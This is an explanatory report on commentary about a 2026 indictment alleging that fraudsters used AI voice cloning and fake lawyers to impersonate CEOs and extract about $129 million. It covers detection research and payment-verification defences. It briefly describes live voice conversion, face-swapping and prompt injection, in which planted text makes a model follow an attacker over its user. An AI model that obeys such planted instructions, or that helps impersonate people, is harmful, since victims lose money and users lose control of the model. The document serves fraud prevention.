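# Verification and trust after the $129 million AI CEO impersonation indictment: what commentators said in November 2026

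## The indictment and the people who commented on it

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men and their co-conspirators of taking about $129 million from companies in the United States and elsewhere. The group allegedly used a form of CEO fraud, in which someone posing as a company's chief executive tells an employee to send money. Prosecutors say the group used artificial intelligence to copy executives' voices, and sometimes their faces, on calls to staff, and then had a fake lawyer back up the fake executive. The case drew comment through the rest of the month because any company's employees may need to tell whether to make a payment when they hear the boss ask for it.

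The overlapping terms "deepfake" and "voice cloning" recur in the coverage, and Miller (2026) used both for the case in *3 accused of using AI to impersonate CEOs in $129M fraud scheme*. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Voice cloning is narrower and means producing new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. A cloned voice on a phone call is therefore also a deepfake.

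### The charges and where they stand

An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, not proof of guilt. This one, S3 26 Cr. 168 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, is a superseding indictment, meaning it replaced an earlier version. The public first learned of it from a U.S. Department of Justice press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which is the source of most of what newspapers printed about the case.

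The defendants are Jacob Soall, 41, Sharon Hazan, 54, and Guy Sheetrit, 42. Each faces the same seven counts, which Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists in full:

- one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and one of wire fraud, which is fraud carried out through electronic communications;
- two counts of aggravated identity theft, which is the use of a real person's identity in the course of another serious crime;
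- one count of conspiracy to launder money and two of money laundering.

The maximum sentence is 20 years for each of the five fraud and laundering counts and two years for each of the two identity theft counts. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, wrote that the men face up to 104 years in prison. That number is the sum of all seven maximums and does not predict what a judge would impose after a conviction.

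Prosecutors say Soall mainly played lawyers from the United Kingdom, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", while Hazan and Sheetrit mainly laundered the proceeds. News accounts of the indictment say the group impersonated the chief executive, but do not attribute that role to any one of the three. Hazan was convicted of conspiracy to commit bank fraud in 2008, also in New York. Prosecutors quote him as boasting that he had laundered money since 1994, and that he had laundered more than $400 million in the past three years. Greig combined the two boasts into $400 million since 1994.

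The authorities arrested Soall in Spain on 17 June 2026, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom on 7 September. Extradition requests for all three were pending when prosecutors announced the case. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* reports that one defendant faces extradition from London, who must be Sheetrit given the places of arrest. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* gives different arrest dates, 17 July for Soall and 7 September for Hazan, but the Justice Department's dates are the ones to use.

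Soall's nationality is less clear. Greig calls Soall Spanish. The Jerusalem Post describes Soall as a dual Spanish-British national and Sheetrit as a dual Israeli-Emirati one. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, a report for the Israeli news site Ynet, wrote only that Soall lives in Spain and the United Kingdom and that Sheetrit, an Israeli, also resides in the United Arab Emirates. The Associated Press reported that the three defendants come from Spain, the UK, Israel and the Emirates, without matching countries to individuals. The Justice Department's headline refers only to "foreign nationals". All of these descriptions are compatible with Soall having ties to both Spain and Britain, so "Spanish" alone is probably incomplete. Only the Jerusalem Post reports that Soall has British citizenship.

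The defence has said little. In a report that ABC News ran as *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the Associated Press said that lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately answer an email and that it was unclear whether Hazan had a lawyer. The law presumes all three innocent, and everything below about what they did is the prosecution's account, which no trial has tested.

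### The alleged routine

Prosecutors say the group repeated the same scheme, with small variations, between 2024 and 2026. The group first chose an employee, often someone in the accounts department, and sent them an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. Edelson reports that the message sometimes came through an electronic signature platform such as DocuSign, which companies use for real contracts.

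A phone or video call followed, in which the group allegedly used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and, in some cases, face. The impersonator then sent the employee to another member of the group, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm working on the same deal. According to Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, the group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, so an employee who looked up the name would probably have found it.

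The lawyer eventually told the employee to wire a large sum to an account the conspirators controlled. Bot Mutiny lists accounts in nine countries: Austria, China, Greece, Portugal, Singapore, Slovakia, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Once the money arrived, the group allegedly converted it into cryptocurrency to hide where it came from and who owned it, then divided it up.

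News reports differ on how much of this involved AI. Greig writes that the group used it to look and sound like both the executives and the lawyers, and the Justice Department's general description of the scheme also covers both. The step-by-step account, however, describes AI in the call from the supposed chief executive, and a man with a handwritten script for the lawyers. Prosecutors may believe that AI altered the lawyers' voices too, but the published details do not establish this for any particular call. They also leave out the names of the tools and how the imitation worked, as Bot Mutiny points out. Nobody outside the case can therefore judge how good the copies were.

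Reports also differ in how they describe the victims' employees, and this matters more for the arguments about prevention. Greig writes of "lower-level employees". Jamie McDonald, the US attorney whose office brought the case, spoke of corporate executives. Brinsa, working from the indictment, describes people in accounting with enough authority to approve a large wire, and Edelson also describes employees with authority to transfer large sums. Their description is more useful because the group did not need to steal a password or break into a payment system if it could persuade somebody who already had the power to pay.

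Either authentication or authorization can fail in such a case. Authentication means establishing that the person sending a message or making a call is who they claim to be. Authorization means establishing that those entitled to approve a payment have approved it under the company's own rules. Suppose the real chief executive calls the accounts department and asks for $3 million to go out today. The call is authentic, but if the company's rules require the finance director's signature on any payment above $1 million, the payment is unauthorized until the director signs.

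### What "super intelligence" means here

The press release never uses the term "artificial intelligence". In its wording, the men allegedly used "super intelligence", shortened to "SI", and it quotes McDonald as warning of "SI-enabled crime". In debates about the future of AI, superintelligence usually means a system that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, so a reader who knows the word from those debates could take this for a startling claim.

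Prosecutors do not allege this. In the release, the phrase refers to software that imitates a voice or a face, and Brinsa notes that the indictment uses "artificial intelligence" at the same point. News organisations mostly switched to "AI" without comment. Li (2026), in *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*, for instance, reports McDonald as saying that AI holds great promise, where the original statement says "SI technology". The release's wording does not affect the charges, but it makes the technology sound more exotic than the allegations require.

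### Victims and losses

The Justice Department itemises six losses. It identifies the companies by industry and place only, and Bot Mutiny reproduces the exact amounts.

| Victim | Location | Alleged loss |
|---|---|---|
| Financial technology company | United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company | Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system | Missouri (headquarters) | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company | Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
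| Hospital system | California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank | Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |
| **Six victims together** | | **$31,943,796** |

News reports differ mostly because of rounding. Greig truncates the Rhode Island bank's loss to $2.6 million, while *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (Markovic, 2026) rounds it to $2.7 million. Some reports call the British company a "tech company", and some describe the hospital systems as single hospitals. The total appears as "more than $100 million", "$129 million" or "$130 million". The first two figures come from the release, which opens with the lower one and later gives "more than $129 million". The third is a headline writer's rounding.

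The six losses make up only about a quarter of the alleged total, which leaves some $97 million without a public breakdown. At the average of the six, about $5.3 million, the remainder would correspond to roughly eighteen more losses. But there is no way to know whether the six are typical, and prosecutors may well have picked the clearest ones. According to the Associated Press, the indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. Even if the number of paying victims were several times this estimate, most of the approaches must have failed.

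One recorded attempt failed when the back office of a New York investment bank stopped a transfer of about $2.85 million that an employee had authorized in October 2024. Bot Mutiny observes that the release gives no information on whether the authorities have recovered any of the money that was sent.

### Reporting and comment

A search for reactions to the case finds many articles, but few contain an opinion. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* is largely the Associated Press story under another headline. Li's article, for the magazine of the American Bar Association, credits the Guardian and the US attorney's office and contains no advice for lawyers, although the scheme allegedly depended on impersonating them. Greig's article, for The Record, follows the release. These articles agree because they share a source, so their number doesn't strengthen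 the allegations. The reports that drew on the indictment are more useful. The Associated Press mentions the thousands of targets, and Edelson mentions the signature platforms and the stopped transfer.

The security trade press has commercial ties to the industry it covers. The Record belongs to Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about cyber threats, and Help Net Security, where Markovic is managing editor, carries advertising from the security industry. Neither article on the indictment recommends a product. Markovic adds to the release by citing a survey from the research firm Gartner, in which 41% of chief information security officers reported at least one incident in the past 12 months involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36% reported one on a video call. The figures do not show how many of the incidents cost anyone money.

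Officials also made general comments. McDonald encouraged individuals and businesses "to consider how to best protect themselves" but did not suggest any measures. James C. Barnacle Jr., who heads the FBI's New York field office, said the alleged scheme showed how criminals can exploit advanced technology for large-scale fraud.

Among the independent writers, Markus Brinsa, who runs the site Chatbots Behaving Badly, has the most to say about the case. In a short comment piece published there on 9 November, he cites both the indictment and the release. He argues that the story around the cloned voice was more persuasive than the voice itself, and that companies' payment checks deserve more attention than they get. The article promotes no product or service. Bot Mutiny, a small site that sells advertising, published a piece on 7 November that is careful reporting rather than commentary, with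 a separate passage on what officials left out.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US non-profit that defends press freedom and trains journalists in digital security, also responded during November.

The best-known commentator is Bruce Schneier, a security writer who signs a monthly newsletter, Schneier (2026), as a fellow and lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School. *Three People Arrested for AI-Enhanced Impersonation Fraud* (Schneier, 2026), his blog post of 11 November, consists of two sentences around a long quotation from the Guardian. In the first, he remarks on how lucrative the crime can be. The post contains no recommendations, so it can't be cited in support of code words, call-backs or the other defences that people discuss in connection with the case. Two days earlier, in *AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), he had divided the field into security of AI, security with AI and security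 from AI. That post does not mention the indictment, but protecting a company's accounts department from a cloned voice is clearly a problem of the last kind.

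## What AI added to an old fraud

Fraudsters were posing as chief executives to take money from companies before software could copy a voice, so commentators on this case disagree about how much AI contributed to it. If the copied voice made the fraud work, better detection of copied voices might stop the next one. If the voice only strengthened a deception that already worked without it, a company that could detect every copy would still be exposed.

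### Schneier's three classes

In his 11 November post, Schneier remarks on "how lucrative this crime can be". He then divides the field into "security of AI, security with AI, and security from AI", and places the case in the last category. He doesn't define the categories there, and his 9 November post only lists them and urges researchers to understand which one they are working on.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards, divides the field in much the same way. In draft guidelines on AI and cybersecurity, it separates securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting cyberattacks that use AI. In slides about the guidelines, NIST calls the third "protecting the enterprise from AI", which is very close to Schneier's phrase.

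Security of AI means protecting an AI system from attack. In prompt injection, for example, someone plants instructions in text that an AI model will read, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Schneier and Bharath Raghavan published an essay on the problem in January 2026. Security with AI means using AI for defence, for instance to find flaws in software so that its makers can fix them. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026), posted on 2 November, quotes a comment that 3% of all the critical software bugs ever recorded had turned up in the previous month, and agrees that "it is a new world". Security from AI means protecting people and organisations against attackers who use AI, as the group allegedly did when it copied executives' voices.

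Nobody is accused of breaking into an AI system, so defenses against prompt injection would not have protected the accounts departments. Brinsa likewise writes that "no model malfunctioned" and that, if prosecutors are right, the voice cloning did what its users wanted.

But Schneier sorts cases by the attacker's tool, so security from AI includes both frauds that depend entirely on a cloned voice and frauds in which the voice made almost no difference. It also includes attacks that require quite different defences, such as a program that finds holes in a company's software and a fraudulent telephone call. The classes can also overlap, since a bank that used AI to detect cloned voices would be practising both security with AI and security from AI.

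The post gives no advice on how to verify a payment. Schneier wrote more about AI in November, but on other subjects. The longest piece, *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026), appeared on his blog on 13 November and adapts a speech he gave in August, three months before prosecutors unsealed the indictment. It divides AI hacking into three kinds: people hack AI systems, people use AI to hack other systems, and AI systems hack things on their own without anyone intending it. He thinks the first kind matters least. He uses "hacking" broadly, to cover anything a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted, such as a loophole in a tax code. The alleged fraud would fit that definition well, because an employee who had the power to pay made the payment, but the essay is not advice on CEO fraud.

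### New technology, old scheme

McDonald, the US attorney, called the technology "groundbreaking". Brinsa quotes the word but disagrees with its emphasis, arguing that the scheme "runs on something much older". He doesn't name it, but the rest of his article suggests he means the ordinary willingness to trust official-looking documents and people who sound senior.

Brinsa's best evidence is an email reproduced in the indictment. On 8 October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about joining a deal already under way. It came through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached, and it named an outside lawyer to call. A competent fraudster could have prepared all of this without AI. He concludes that most of what made the voice convincing "was built around it".

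McDonald's and Brinsa's views are compatible. The US attorney was describing the technology and Brinsa the scheme, and a fraudster can use a new tool to commit an old crime. The official term "super intelligence" is no sign that prosecutors found the group's tools unusually powerful. US agencies now use the term for AI in general, and prosecutors were probably following that usage. The standards agency's web page for its guidelines is titled *Cyber SI Profile*, although the document itself still has "AI" in its name. *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a National Security Agency release that refers to "Frontier SI companies".

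Danny Palmer, a longtime cybersecurity journalist, takes a position between the two. In *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*, published on 12 November (Palmer, 2026), he accepts that fraud is old but argues that deepfakes have "super-charged" it. He treats the alleged scheme as a development of business email compromise, in which a fraudster sends payment instructions from an email account that seems to belong to a manager or supplier. He writes that the techniques are the same, but fraudsters now add convincing audio or video of the boss, made from media interviews and other public appearances. He also stresses the difference in power, since an employee who wonders why the chief executive is calling about a secret deal may still find it hard to refuse.

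Palmer supports the claim about quality with his own experience. A friend posted a deepfake video of himself on LinkedIn next to a real one, and Palmer couldn't tell which was which, although he had followed the technology for years and known the man for decades. But that was a finished recording. On a live call, a deepfake has to respond to questions as they come, which is harder, and Palmer's story doesn't show how well the tools can do that.

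Palmer's figures on losses come from Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software. By its count, fraud involving deepfakes cost victims $35 million in 2020 and more than $1 billion in 2025. He adds that the group in this case allegedly took almost four times the 2020 total. Losses probably did grow, but these totals can't measure how much deepfakes added. If a fraudster uses a copied voice in a scheme that would have succeeded anyway, the whole loss still counts as a deepfake loss. The comparison with 2020 is also uneven, because the 2020 total covers one year and the alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026.

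Carl Heaton, who writes for the Sheffield technology consultancy Steelwise, takes a view closer to Brinsa's. In *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, Heaton (2026) argues that the fraud succeeded because the victims' payment process allowed a convincing voice to authorise a payment, and that it did not need perfect fakes. His point about the payment process is consistent with the allegations, but no one outside the case can know whether the fakes needed to be perfect, since no recording of a call is public. Heaton's article of 27 November also reports that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges. Three weeks earlier, they had not immediately answered the Associated Press.

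### CEO fraud before voice cloning

Earlier schemes support Brinsa's claim that the fraud is old. Groups of French and Israeli fraudsters ran the same kind of scheme by telephone and email. Fox News carried a report on eight suspects arrested in Israel, whom the authorities accused of calling companies in Europe, posing as senior executives and ordering large transfers to accounts they controlled. Prosecutors in New York allege essentially the same scheme, with the addition of a copied voice. The same report says that criminals around the world used the tactic and that it had cost companies an estimated $1.8 billion in two years.

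The Algemeiner's *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel* describes what may be the same prosecution in more detail. Four recent immigrants from France allegedly took about $10 million from five European companies. They allegedly created false email accounts and sent forged documents telling employees to pay through a new "clearing firm", which belonged to shell companies with accounts in the defendants' names. They allegedly posed as a Chanel employee and persuaded the perfume retailer ICI Paris XL to send almost $6.2 million to a bank account in Bulgaria. They also allegedly posed as the chief executive of Mars and got the supermarket chain Corato to pay them nearly $365,000 that it owed to Mars. Some of the other companies they approached did not pay. The article names Gilbert Chikli, who was wanted by the French authorities but living openly in Israel at the time, as the pioneer of the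 method.

These sums are relevant to Schneier's remark about how lucrative the crime can be. Of the six losses that prosecutors itemise in the New York case, only the British financial technology company's is larger than ICI Paris XL's. The fraudsters took ICI Paris XL's money using forged correspondence in the name of a supplier's employee, not a chief executive. The older estimate of $1.8 billion in two years works out at $900 million a year, not far below Surfshark's figure for all deepfake fraud in 2025. The two estimates cover different things and neither is precise, so they can't show whether the crime has grown, but they do show that it was already highly profitable without AI.

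In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader who signs as Clive Robinson argues that new technologies bring frauds that look new, and that these frauds fade once people get used to the technology or stop using it. He recalls an accountant caught up in what he describes as the first major fraud by fax machine. Telex, an older network for sending typed messages between offices, had a legal status, and people wrongly assumed that a fax had it too.

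He gives no date or names for the fax case, so it is weak evidence. The mechanism is still plausible, and it fits voice cloning well. For a century a familiar voice on the telephone was a fairly good sign of who was speaking, and many people still rely on it even though software has made it less reliable. His prediction that such frauds fade is less convincing for voice cloning. CEO fraud has already moved from telephone and email to cloned voices, and familiarity with the earlier versions did not end it.

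### The cloned voice of 2019

It can be hard to establish whether a fraudster used AI to impersonate an executive, as an early reported case shows. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that a British energy company had sent about €220,000 to an account in Hungary after a phone call from a man who sounded like the head of its German parent. The claim that AI was involved came from a Mr Kirsch, who worked for the company's insurer and believed the callers had used commercial voice-generating software.

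Schneier on Security (2019) covered the story that September, and some readers were unconvinced. A commenter called Tatütata objected that the whole account rested on speculation. "Why couldn't it have been an impersonator?" he asked, pointing out that radio pranksters regularly fool public figures without AI. The objection is a good one, because a human mimic would have left the victim with the same impression. A belief about how somebody produced a voice is weak evidence unless there is a recording to analyse or a trace of the software.

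Tatütata also mentioned that payments have become faster. Fifteen or twenty years earlier, an employee might have had to walk to the bank with a paper slip at the end of the day, which left time for second thoughts. Electronic payment removed that delay, so some of the recent growth in this kind of fraud may be due to faster payments rather than AI.

Another reader, Thunderbird, thought that most workers would obey an important person on the phone even without paperwork, unless their company had always held its senior people to the rules. Palmer made the same point about power seven years later. But deference explains only part of the fraud, because the employee must first believe that the caller is the chief executive, and a good copy of the voice helps with that.

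The claim that AI was involved is stronger in the New York case than it was in 2019, because it comes from prosecutors who obtained an indictment and had three suspects arrested. The earlier claim was the opinion of an insurer's employee. The doubt is now narrower, but the public still can't tell which calls involved AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, writes only of "voices and/or images", and Palmer also notes the uncertainty about the lawyers' voices.

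### What AI plausibly changed

AI has probably made convincing impersonation cheaper. Fraudsters once needed a gifted mimic to sound like a particular executive, and the mimic needed time to learn each voice. Software needs recordings, which are easy to find for anyone who gives interviews, and its users can move on to another company's chief executive as soon as they have recordings of that person. Prosecutors have not said what the group paid for its tools or how long each voice took to copy, so nobody can calculate the saving.

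By making impersonation easier, AI should also let a group approach more companies, but the number of targets in this case is weak evidence that it did. Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies in more than a year and a half. If that means at least 2,000 companies in about 20 months, the group approached a hundred or more a month, far too many for one mimic to study. But it allegedly made first contact by email, and fraudsters could send thousands of emails long before they had AI. The copied voice mattered only for employees who replied and then took a call, and the number who did isn't public.

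The greater credibility of live calls is probably the most important of the three changes. In the older version of the fraud, calling an employee who knew the executive's voice was risky, so the fraudster had to choose employees who didn't or keep to email. With a good copy of the voice, a call can remove the doubts that the email raised. The method can evidently work, since an employee of the design firm Arup in Hong Kong sent $25.6 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues, as Fortune (2024) reported.

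A fraud at the Italian private bank Fideuram, which came to light shortly before the indictment, suggests that criminals use AI only where they need it. According to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026), the bank transferred $108 million after someone posed as its chief executive on WhatsApp and someone else called in what was reportedly the cloned voice of a lawyer. About €36 million was still missing at the end of September. Impersonating the chief executive took little more than a false WhatsApp account. In the New York case, the clearest allegation is that AI was used to impersonate the chief executive, while the person playing the lawyer used a handwritten script. Fideuram lost almost as much as all the victims in the New York case allegedly lost together, so the size of a loss is a poor guide to how much AI was used.

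### What the indictment does not show

The published allegations don't establish how many of the losses depended on AI. The $129 million is the total the group allegedly took by all its methods, including the emails, the nondisclosure agreements and the fake lawyers. Some employees may have believed the email and barely listened to the voice. Others may have had doubts until they heard what sounded like their boss, and in those cases AI probably made the difference. The attempt on the New York investment bank doesn't help separate the two groups, because the employee there was also deceived and the back office stopped the money.

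To find out whether the cloned voices made the difference, an investigator would want to compare how often employees paid after a call with a cloned voice, after a call from an ordinary impostor, and after an email alone. Testimony from the employees would also help, especially on whether they knew the chief executive's voice well enough for a copy to matter. A trial may bring out some of this evidence, but none of the offences charged requires the use of AI, so a jury could convict all three men without deciding the question.

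## Why a familiar voice or face does not prove who gave an instruction

An accounts employee on a call with the chief executive can't inspect the software at the other end. The employee can only judge whether the voice sounds right and, on video, whether the face looks right. Several commentators argue, in different ways, that this judgement is no longer a good enough reason to send money. None of them sets out the whole argument, but their remarks fit together in four steps:

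1. Employees treat recognising a person as proof that the person is there.
2. Software can produce a recognisable voice or face during a live call.
3. Recognition therefore no longer separates the real executive from an impostor.
4. Even if the real executive is on the line, the call does not by itself authorize a payment.

Commentators state steps 1 and 4 fairly directly and mostly take step 2 for granted. Step 3 is a reconstruction. Heaton comes closest to it when he says a business should not be asking whether its people would spot a fake voice, but he doesn't argue that they couldn't. Schneier's post contains none of the four steps.

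### Recognition as proof

Lewis (2026) opens *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Stupidity* with a call from the chief executive. You recognise his voice, he needs millions wired overseas, and "You follow orders." Palmer writes that people "really believe" they are talking to their boss. Neither cites an employee who was deceived, and no victim's account of a call is public. In this case, the claim that people trust a familiar voice therefore rests on the prosecution's outline and on common experience.

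Common experience suggests that people trust a familiar voice, since hardly anyone asks a relative on the telephone to prove who they are. Unlike a deliberate check such as asking for a password, recognition happens before the listener has decided to check anything. An employee can recognise the boss and move on to the request without noticing that they have accepted the caller's identity.

Lewis goes too far when he adds that "apparently, nobody thought to call the real boss". Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies, and the public knows about the ones that paid. Many employees at the other companies may have called the real chief executive and stopped the fraud, which would have left no loss for prosecutors to list.

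### Copying a person during a live call

Fraudsters can use a copied voice in a conversation in two ways. In text-to-speech, a person or a language model writes a sentence, and the software speaks it in the target's voice. In voice conversion, a person talks normally, and the software repeats the speech in the target's voice a moment later, keeping the words and much of the timing. Voice conversion suits this kind of fraud because the caller can respond to an unexpected question as quickly as anyone else.

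Neither method needs much material. Jessica Barker, who jointly runs the security consultancy Cygenta, told a conference in Denver that 12 seconds of audio, or even five, can be enough to clone a voice "very convincingly", according to *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026). That is a practitioner's estimate, and a clone that is convincing for one sentence may not stay convincing through a ten-minute conversation. The minimum hardly matters for chief executives who often speak in public, because much longer recordings of them are available.

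Copying a face live is harder. A face-swapping program tracks the operator's head and expressions through a webcam and draws another person's face over the operator's in each frame. Frank on Fraud's *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud* describes an alleged example at Telekom Malaysia, where US prosecutors have charged three employees over a $20 million fraud. Managers allegedly recruited a man to sit an exit interview in the name of an employee who had left almost five years earlier. When the human resources representative asked for video, they allegedly bought him a high-quality laptop and used software to give him the former employee's face. The blog's guess is that the software was DeepFace Live.

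If the allegation is true, a few managers with no known expertise in AI used a good laptop to run a live face-swap on a company call. The call is weaker evidence that such swaps convince people, because the representative was not a close colleague checking a well-known face, and the blog says the whole scheme began to unravel with that call. Barker says attackers clone voices more often than they fake video, which they tend to keep for specific, valuable targets. The New York allegations fit this pattern, since they describe AI usually imitating the executive's voice and only sometimes the face.

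### How well people tell copies from originals

Software can imitate a person live, and two experiments on voices suggest that listeners mostly can't hear the difference.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine, Rosi and colleagues (2025) played listeners samples of 80 voices, half of them human and half made with AI, and asked which were human. Listeners judged cloned voices to be human 58% of the time, almost as often as real human voices (62%). They judged AI voices that weren't copied from a particular person to be human only 41% of the time.

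That experiment tested whether a voice sounds human, but an employee on a call wants to know whether it is the boss's. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. When participants compared a clone with a recording of the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When they heard single clips and had to say whether each voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time. The 80% figure is more worrying for an accounts department, because a fraudster only needs a voice that the listener mistakes for the boss's.

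Studies of faces have found similar results. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants in total. Average accuracy on video was 57%, and the margin of error included 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

All of this research differs from a call to the accounts department, where a fake could be harder or easier to detect. Participants knew that some of the material was fake, whereas an employee at work has had no such warning. Traditional telephone lines also remove the highest and lowest frequencies, and with them some of the clues a careful listener might use. But participants generally judged strangers from short recordings, while an employee who has worked with the chief executive for ten years knows how that person jokes, hesitates and ends a call, and can ask a question. None of the three works measures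 how often a close colleague falls for a live clone. The tools have improved since the researchers made their samples, so today's error rates are probably higher, if anything.

CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* reports a much starker figure. According to Doppel, a company that sells protection against this sort of deception, fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. Random guessing between "real" and "fake" would be right half the time, so the 10% can't be an ordinary accuracy rate. It may be the share of people who passed some stricter test, but without the method, the figure adds nothing to the experiments.

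### What recognition is still worth

The conclusion that recognition "no longer separates" real from fake is slightly too strong, and a calculation shows by how much. Suppose an employee receives an odd request by email, thinks there is a 20% chance it is fraudulent, and then gets a call from someone claiming to be the chief executive. Allowing for colds and bad phone lines, the employee would recognise the real executive's voice 95% of the time.

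If an impostor has to rely on mimicry and succeeds only 5% of the time, recognising the voice is strong evidence, because recognition is 19 times as likely with the real executive as with an impostor. It lowers the chance of fraud from 20% to about 1.3%. If the impostor has a clone that passes 80% of the time, as in the matching test by Barrington and colleagues, recognition is only about 1.2 times as likely with the real executive, and it lowers the chance of fraud only to about 17%.

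The 20%, 95% and 5% are invented, and a laboratory result won't transfer exactly to a telephone call, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on these details. Once most impostors can pass, the employee learns very little when a caller passes, and the request is nearly as suspicious after the call as before. The danger is that the employee still reacts as if the risk had dropped to 1.3%.

With the same numbers, a voice that sounds wrong is still informative, because it raises the chance of fraud from 20% to 50%. So an employee has good reason to stop when the voice seems off, even though a voice that seems right offers almost no reassurance.

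### How often deepfakes reach companies

The most widely quoted evidence on how often these attacks happen is the Gartner survey that Markovic cited alongside the indictment. *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. Between March and May 2026, Gartner surveyed 297 chief information security officers or their equivalents about social engineering, which means manipulating people instead of breaking into systems.

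About 122 companies (41%) reported at least one incident involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and about 107 (36%) reported one on a video call. Some companies presumably reported both, so the two figures can't be added, and the share with at least one kind of incident could be anywhere between 41% and 77%. Even if the 297 were a random sample of all such officers, each figure would have a margin of error of between five and six percentage points.

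Self-reporting is the bigger difficulty. Security officers can report only what their companies noticed, so the count misses any clone that nobody questioned. They may also count a human mimic, or a stranger on a bad line, as a deepfake. Gibson does not mention any recordings or forensic analysis behind the answers. "At least one incident" could mean one clumsy attempt or fifty expensive successes. Gartner also sells advice to the kind of executive it surveyed.

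Journalists have made the result even less clear. In Kobie (2026), *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, the word "hit" in the headline suggests that the incidents succeeded, but the text describes the same incidents as "attempts". Page omits the reference to audio calls and applies the 41% to deepfakes in general.

Other surveys have produced much higher figures. SC Media UK's *Beware of the fakes* cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which almost two in three organisations had faced a deepfake attack. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that in September 2026, three quarters of security leaders in another survey said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. The figures of two thirds, 41% and 75% don't form a trend, because the surveys measured different things. The first counted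 any deepfake attack, the second a deepfake on an audio call, and the third a suspected incident, and looser definitions produce higher figures. Together the surveys support the claim that security chiefs at a large minority of companies, at least, believe they have faced deepfakes, but they can't establish how often a copied voice deceived anyone.

### The Arup video call

The fraud against Arup, the British engineering and design firm, is a harder case for anyone who trusts calls, because the employee doubted the request at first. In January 2024 a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, a message designed to trick its reader.

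The employee then accepted an invitation to a video conference and saw what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee set the doubts aside and made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

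The employee gave the call the weight it would have deserved ten years before, so a suspicion that was well above 20% in the earlier calculation fell sharply. Letting the call outweigh the email seemed sensible, because an email is easy to forge and a meeting with several known colleagues seems much harder to forge. The number of faces probably made the mistake worse. Five colleagues who agree look like five independent confirmations, but they count as only one if the same group of fraudsters controls them all.

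The case is less useful as evidence that software can imitate people live, because the police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the executives in advance and used AI to add fake voices. The figures on screen reportedly had the employee introduce themselves, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, with almost no conversation. That makes the fraud look crude, and an employee who had insisted on a conversation might have exposed it. But a meeting in which senior people give orders and then leave would not alarm everybody, and live tools have since made pre-recorded video much less necessary.

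The choice of channel mattered as much as the quality of the images. The fraudsters arranged the meeting, so the employee who joined it only moved from one channel they controlled to another. Hanging up and ringing head office on a known number (a call-back) would have tested the request, which a closer look at the faces could not do.

### When the caller really is the boss

Even if a company could be certain that every voice on its phones was genuine, its payments would still not be safe.

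Brinsa makes the clearest case for checking a payment even when the caller is genuine. He imagines an employee who hangs up and reaches the chief executive on a number the company already has. "Even if the deal checks out", he writes, someone who was not on the call still has to confirm the receiving account. He wants the company to back an employee who holds the payment in the meantime, "even if the caller really is the boss". Heaton's criticism of the victims' payment process supports the same conclusion, because a process that relies on a voice to approve payments is just as weak when the voice is real.

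Neither explains why a genuine executive's word should not be enough, but there are at least three reasons. The executive may lack the authority to order the payment alone, may be dishonest, or may have been deceived by someone posing as a supplier or lawyer. In the last case, a voice check would correctly confirm the caller's identity, but the money would still go to a criminal.

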